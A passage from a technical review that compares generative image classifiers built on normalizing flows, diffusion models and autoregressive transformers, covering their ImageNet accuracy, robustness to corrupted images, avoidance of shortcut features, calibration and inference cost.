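The score-based classifier made only 38 more errors than the Wide ResNet on 10,000 test images. Its training loss is as imbalanced as the plain flow's, so the imbalance can't fully explain why the flow failed. A good density model isn't necessarily an accurate classifier, since PixelCNN++ has slightly better bits per dimension but the worst accuracy in the table.

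Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that a generative classifier no longer has to give up likelihood for accuracy. The comparison with earlier flows supports them. However, the best density model they list scores 2.49 bits per dimension, about 1,900 bits per image better than theirs, and they didn't test whether extra weight on the label would raise accuracy further at the expense of density. (Their own comparison table also lists a flow by Mackowiak and colleagues with 67.30% accuracy, but that figure is for ImageNet.)

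The score-based classifier's high accuracy came with little robustness. On CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur, weather and similar effects, it was 76.24% accurate, compared with 74.42% for the Wide ResNet. Without the three kinds of noise, the accuracies were 75.71% and 80.21%. Its advantage came entirely from the noisy images, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise during training. Softmax networks trained with stronger data augmentation reached 89% to 92% over all types of damage. These tests measure accuracy on altered images of the ten classes, and the work includes no AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images.

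### Classifying by denoising error

Solving a differential equation for each of 1,000 classes is very slow, so later diffusion classifiers use the training loss instead. They add noise ε to the image, ask the network to predict ε given a class c, and average the squared error over many noise levels t:

error(x, c) = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖²

A diffusion classifier picks the class with the lowest average denoising error. If each noise level has the right weight, the negative of this average is, up to a constant, a lower bound on log p(x|c). But the most accurate classifiers give every level the same weight, so their scores are neither likelihoods nor bounds on them.

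Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, tested both weightings on DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model. Its ImageNet accuracy was 66.3% when noise levels were weighted as in the true bound and 75.1% when they were weighted equally. The true bound gives more weight to low noise levels, where only fine detail is missing and the class helps little. Equal weights thus have roughly the same effect on a diffusion model as the label weight had on flows, but they change only the scoring.

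A large DiT that they trained themselves reached 77.1%, against 80.3% for ViT-L, a softmax transformer of similar size. The gap is much smaller than it was for the flows, but it remains on ImageNet.

Models that generate better images aren't necessarily better classifiers. SiT, a relative of DiT that learns velocities as a continuous flow does, was only 69.7% accurate. MeanFlow, which can generate an image in one step, did much worse than DiT given the same running time in every version Sudakov and colleagues tried.

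### Predicting an image piece by piece

Autoregressive models give an exact likelihood and need less computation than diffusion models. An encoder first turns the image into a grid of tokens from a fixed codebook. A transformer then predicts each token from the earlier ones and the class, and the likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the actual tokens. One forward pass per class is enough because all the tokens are already known. The likelihood is exact for the tokens but not for the pixels, because the encoder discards some detail.

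*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) classifies images with a model that predicts an image as a series of token grids, from coarse to fine. Classifying directly by the model's likelihood gave 83.30% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The encoder was one weakness because noise too faint to see could change 69% of an image's tokens and shift the likelihood. Averaging the likelihood over ten slightly noisy copies of the image raised accuracy to 88.26%.

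Chen, Inouye and Gao also fine-tuned the model to raise the likelihood of images under the correct label and lower it under wrong ones, relative to a frozen copy. Fine-tuning alone gave 88.68% accuracy, and adding the averaging raised it to 89.72%. Like the label terms in the IB-INN and the reweighted Glow, the fine-tuning is a discriminative correction to maximum likelihood.

The final version, A-VARC+, saves computation by first comparing all classes on the coarsest grids. It then computes the full likelihood for the best ten classes and the averaged likelihood for the best three. The table gives the number of operations per image, in billions.

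| Classifier | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (softmax) | 91.90% | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (softmax) | 94.20% | 16.9 |
| Flow of Mackowiak and colleagues, β = 1 | 51.12% | 9.2 |
| Diffusion classifier (DiT) | 90.30% | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive, direct likelihood | 83.30% | 14,105 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.32% | 4,649 |

A-VARC+ needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier but still over 1,000 times more than the ResNet-50, which is more accurate. The flow reaches 51.12% on 100 classes, whereas Mackowiak and colleagues reported 67.30% for the same model on all 1,000, which should be harder. Carmichael and colleagues had also failed to reproduce the reported accuracy, so this is further evidence that something is wrong with the published weights.

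### The order of prediction

Sudakov and colleagues suspected that token order limits autoregressive classifiers. They trained one copy of RandAR, a model that can generate tokens in any order, with a fixed order (row by row from the top) and another with random orders. On ImageNet, the fixed-order copy was 70.1% accurate. The random-order copy was 67.0% accurate with a single order and 76.9% accurate when averaging over 20 random orders.

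They also measured how well each token's prediction identifies the class. This peaked when the model had seen about 70 of the 256 tokens and then declined. They suggest that with few tokens visible, the model has to fill in class-defining details, but later it can copy from nearby tokens. Kirichenko and colleagues found that coupling layers predict pixels from their neighbours in a similar way, whatever the image shows. If a model can make most of its prediction from neighbours, knowing the class improves that prediction little, which may be why PixelCNN++ and the plain flows classified so badly.

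Averaging over orders is another case in which a bound classifies better than the exact likelihood. For K random orders π, averaging the likelihoods and then taking the logarithm estimates log p(x|c), while averaging the log-likelihoods gives a lower bound on it. With 20 orders and the largest RandAR, the estimate reached 76.0% accuracy and the bound 81.3%. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the bound does better because RandAR is trained on it.

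Arithmetic may also contribute. Suppose two orders give log-likelihoods of −1,000 and −1,010 under class A, and −1,003 and −1,004 under class B. The exact formula takes the logarithm of the average likelihood, which is about −1,000.7 for A and −1,003.4 for B, so A scores higher. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −1,005 for A and −1,003.5 for B, so B scores higher. When the gap between orders is as large as it is under A, the exact formula depends almost entirely on the order with the highest likelihood.

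### Accuracy on changed images

The table compares RandAR with DiT and three networks that don't model the image density. DINOv2 learns features without labels, and a linear classifier uses them. Sudakov and colleagues retrained DINOv2 on ImageNet alone. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the classes, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

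| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 41.3% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 64.6% | 6.1% |
| ViT-L | 80.3% | 40.9% | – | 62.0% | 69.4% | 16.6% |
| DINOv2-XL | 82.7% | 48.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 34.5% |
| DiT-XL | 77.2% | 40.2% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| RandAR-XL | 81.3% | 53.0% | 45.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% | 23.3% |

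RandAR-XL is 1.4 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet, but the generative models were scored on only 2,000 images, so chance could account for much of the gap. At the smaller L size, RandAR scored 78.0% and ViT-L, a supervised softmax transformer, scored 80.3%.

On renditions, sketches and noise, RandAR-XL beats DINOv2 by 4 to 15 points. Chen, Inouye and Gao had found no such advantage for A-VARC+, which classified 34.0% of the sketches correctly, against 45.5% for a ResNet-50 and 53.7% for the diffusion classifier. They attributed the diffusion model's robustness to denoising rather than to its generative objective. RandAR doesn't remove noise, but its averaged score equals, in expectation, the training objective of a masked diffusion model, which predicts hidden tokens from a random visible subset. Both results fit the idea that robustness comes from learning to fill in randomly removed information.

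Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested a different kind of change. A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that often accompanies the class but does not define it. In the CelebA face photographs, for example, few blond people are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can learn to detect women instead. Li and colleagues trained diffusion classifiers on four image datasets and an autoregressive classifier on text comments. The image classifiers use the equally weighted denoising error, and the text classifier uses an exact likelihood.

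| Dataset | Ordinary test, softmax | Ordinary test, generative | Hard test, softmax | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue samples) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

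The harder test measures accuracy on the worst-scoring group, such as blond men in CelebA, or, for Camelyon, on images from a new hospital. The generative classifier beats the softmax network on this test on all five datasets, though rebalancing the classes raised the softmax network to 68.9% on CelebA, almost equal to the generative classifier. On ordinary data from the comments dataset, the generative classifier is almost 11 points less accurate than the softmax network.

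Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training signal. Once a softmax network has used a shortcut to classify most examples confidently, its loss on them is close to zero, so further training teaches it little else. A generative model has to model the whole input, so its gradients don't fade, and their measurements on the comments showed this difference. Adding a density term p(x) to a discriminative text model didn't help, since worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the term and 35.7% without it. The model with the term has the same objective as a hybrid flow, so hybrid flows may not share the advantage.

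Li and colleagues used a toy example to show when generative classifiers can be expected to avoid shortcuts. One feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus a little noise, a second feature (the shortcut) agrees with the label 90% of the time, and about 1,000 more are pure noise. They compared logistic regression with a classifier that fits one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance, the same rule that a flow classifier applies to its latent code. With 16 training examples, the Gaussian classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut, while logistic regression needed thousands of examples to do the same. But when they raised the standard deviation of the reliable feature from 0.15 to 0.6, the Gaussian classifier did worse on both ordinary and hard tests.

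Sudakov and colleagues repeated three of the image tests with different networks. The generative classifiers kept their advantage on CelebA and FMoW. On tissue samples from the new hospital, however, the diffusion model DiT scored between 52.5% and 58.6%, no better than a softmax transformer (53.8% to 58.1%), while the autoregressive model RandAR reached 76.3% to 78.3%. Li and colleagues had already called results on the tissue dataset noisy.

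### Calibration

The main results of these image studies cover accuracy but not calibration, so they don't show whether the class probabilities are better calibrated than a flow's. They may not be, because an exact log-likelihood is a sum over hundreds of tokens or thousands of pixels, and the gap between two classes can easily reach many nats, as it did in FlowGMM. The equally weighted denoising error isn't a log-likelihood, and turning it into probabilities requires a fitted temperature.

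The closest evidence comes from text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests LLaDA-Guard, a masked diffusion language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe by comparing class-conditional scores. Its average ECE of 8.75% was still substantial, but it was the lowest among the moderation models compared, and the model made few errors with more than 90% confidence. Some of the most accurate direct classifiers were less well calibrated.

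### Transformer-based flows

TARFlow and *STARFlow* (2025), which applies the same design to high-resolution images, combine the exact likelihood of a flow with an autoregressive transformer. Each block goes through the patches of an image in order, and for patch d the transformer uses the earlier patches to compute a shift μ and a scale σ:

z_d = (x_d − μ(x_<d)) / σ(x_<d)

As in a coupling layer, the Jacobian is triangular, and the log-determinant is −Σ log σ(x_<d). Successive blocks reverse the order. Computing a likelihood takes one pass because all the patches are available at once, but generating an image proceeds one patch at a time.

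The only classification test of such a flow on real images appears to be the one in *Flowing Backwards*, where TARFlow was about 40% accurate on ImageNet. The method avoids computing 1,000 likelihoods. It feeds the flow the average ē of all the class embeddings (the vectors that tell the network which class to model) and computes the gradient of log p(x|ē) with respect to that vector. For a class with embedding e_k, a linear approximation gives

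log p(x|e_k) ≈ log p(x|ē) + (e_k − ē)·∇ log p(x|ē)

and the class with the largest value wins. One forward and one backward pass are enough, but the approximation is only as good as the assumption that the log-likelihood is nearly linear between ē and e_k. The accuracy roughly matched that of the best linear classifier trained on the flow's internal features, so the shortcut probably isn't hiding a much better classifier.

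Training TARFlow to match a pretrained vision network's features made it more accurate, by an amount that depended on the network. Accuracy rose from 37.43% to between 57% and 59% with DINOv2, but only to 38.99% with CLIP and 37.57% with MAE. All three networks improved the generated images.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained one TARFlow per class, generated labelled images from the flows and computed each image's exact class posterior by Bayes' rule. On the 64-by-64 ImageNet samples generated this way, the best possible classifier would be wrong only 4.03% of the time, so the class densities hardly overlap where the flows generate images. TARFlow's 40% on real photographs comes from a single flow shared by all the classes and an approximate rule, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a classifier built from well-separated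 class densities can misclassify many real photographs.

Nobody seems to have published a calibration or OOD detection test of TARFlow, STARFlow or their successors on real images. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) uses SiT as an OOD detector for ImageNet, but it scores images by SiT's velocity-prediction error rather than its density.

### The cost of one likelihood per class

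A flow with one latent Gaussian per class runs its network once per image, however many classes there are, because the class affects only which mean the latent code is compared with. For the ImageNet flow of Mackowiak and colleagues, comparing one code with 1,000 means takes about 150 million subtractions and as many multiplications, a few percent of the network's 9.1 billion operations. Diffusion and autoregressive models take the class as a network input, so they must run the network again for each class.

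| Classifier | What it compares | Network passes for 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, one latent Gaussian per class | Exact likelihood | 1 |
| TARFlow, gradient method | Linear approximation to the likelihood | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| TARFlow, full Bayes' rule | Exact likelihood | 1,000 |
| Autoregressive, fixed order | Exact likelihood of the tokens | 1,000 |
| RandAR, 20 orders | Lower bound on the token likelihood | 20,000 |
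| Diffusion classifier, 250 noise levels | Equally weighted denoising error | 250,000 |
| Score-based classifier | Exact likelihood, up to numerical error | 1,000 × solver steps |

Sudakov and colleagues found RandAR to be up to 25 times faster than DiT. Discarding unlikely classes early, as A-VARC+ does, reduces computation further, but the first round still has to include every class. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation these classifiers need at inference, especially the diffusion-based ones, "impractically high".

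Separate likelihoods make it easier to add classes. Chen, Inouye and Gao split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-50 trained first on one group and then on the other had 0% accuracy on the first group. They also trained two autoregressive models, one per group, and chose the class with the highest likelihood across both. This method averaged 77.4% accuracy over the two groups, without retraining on earlier images.
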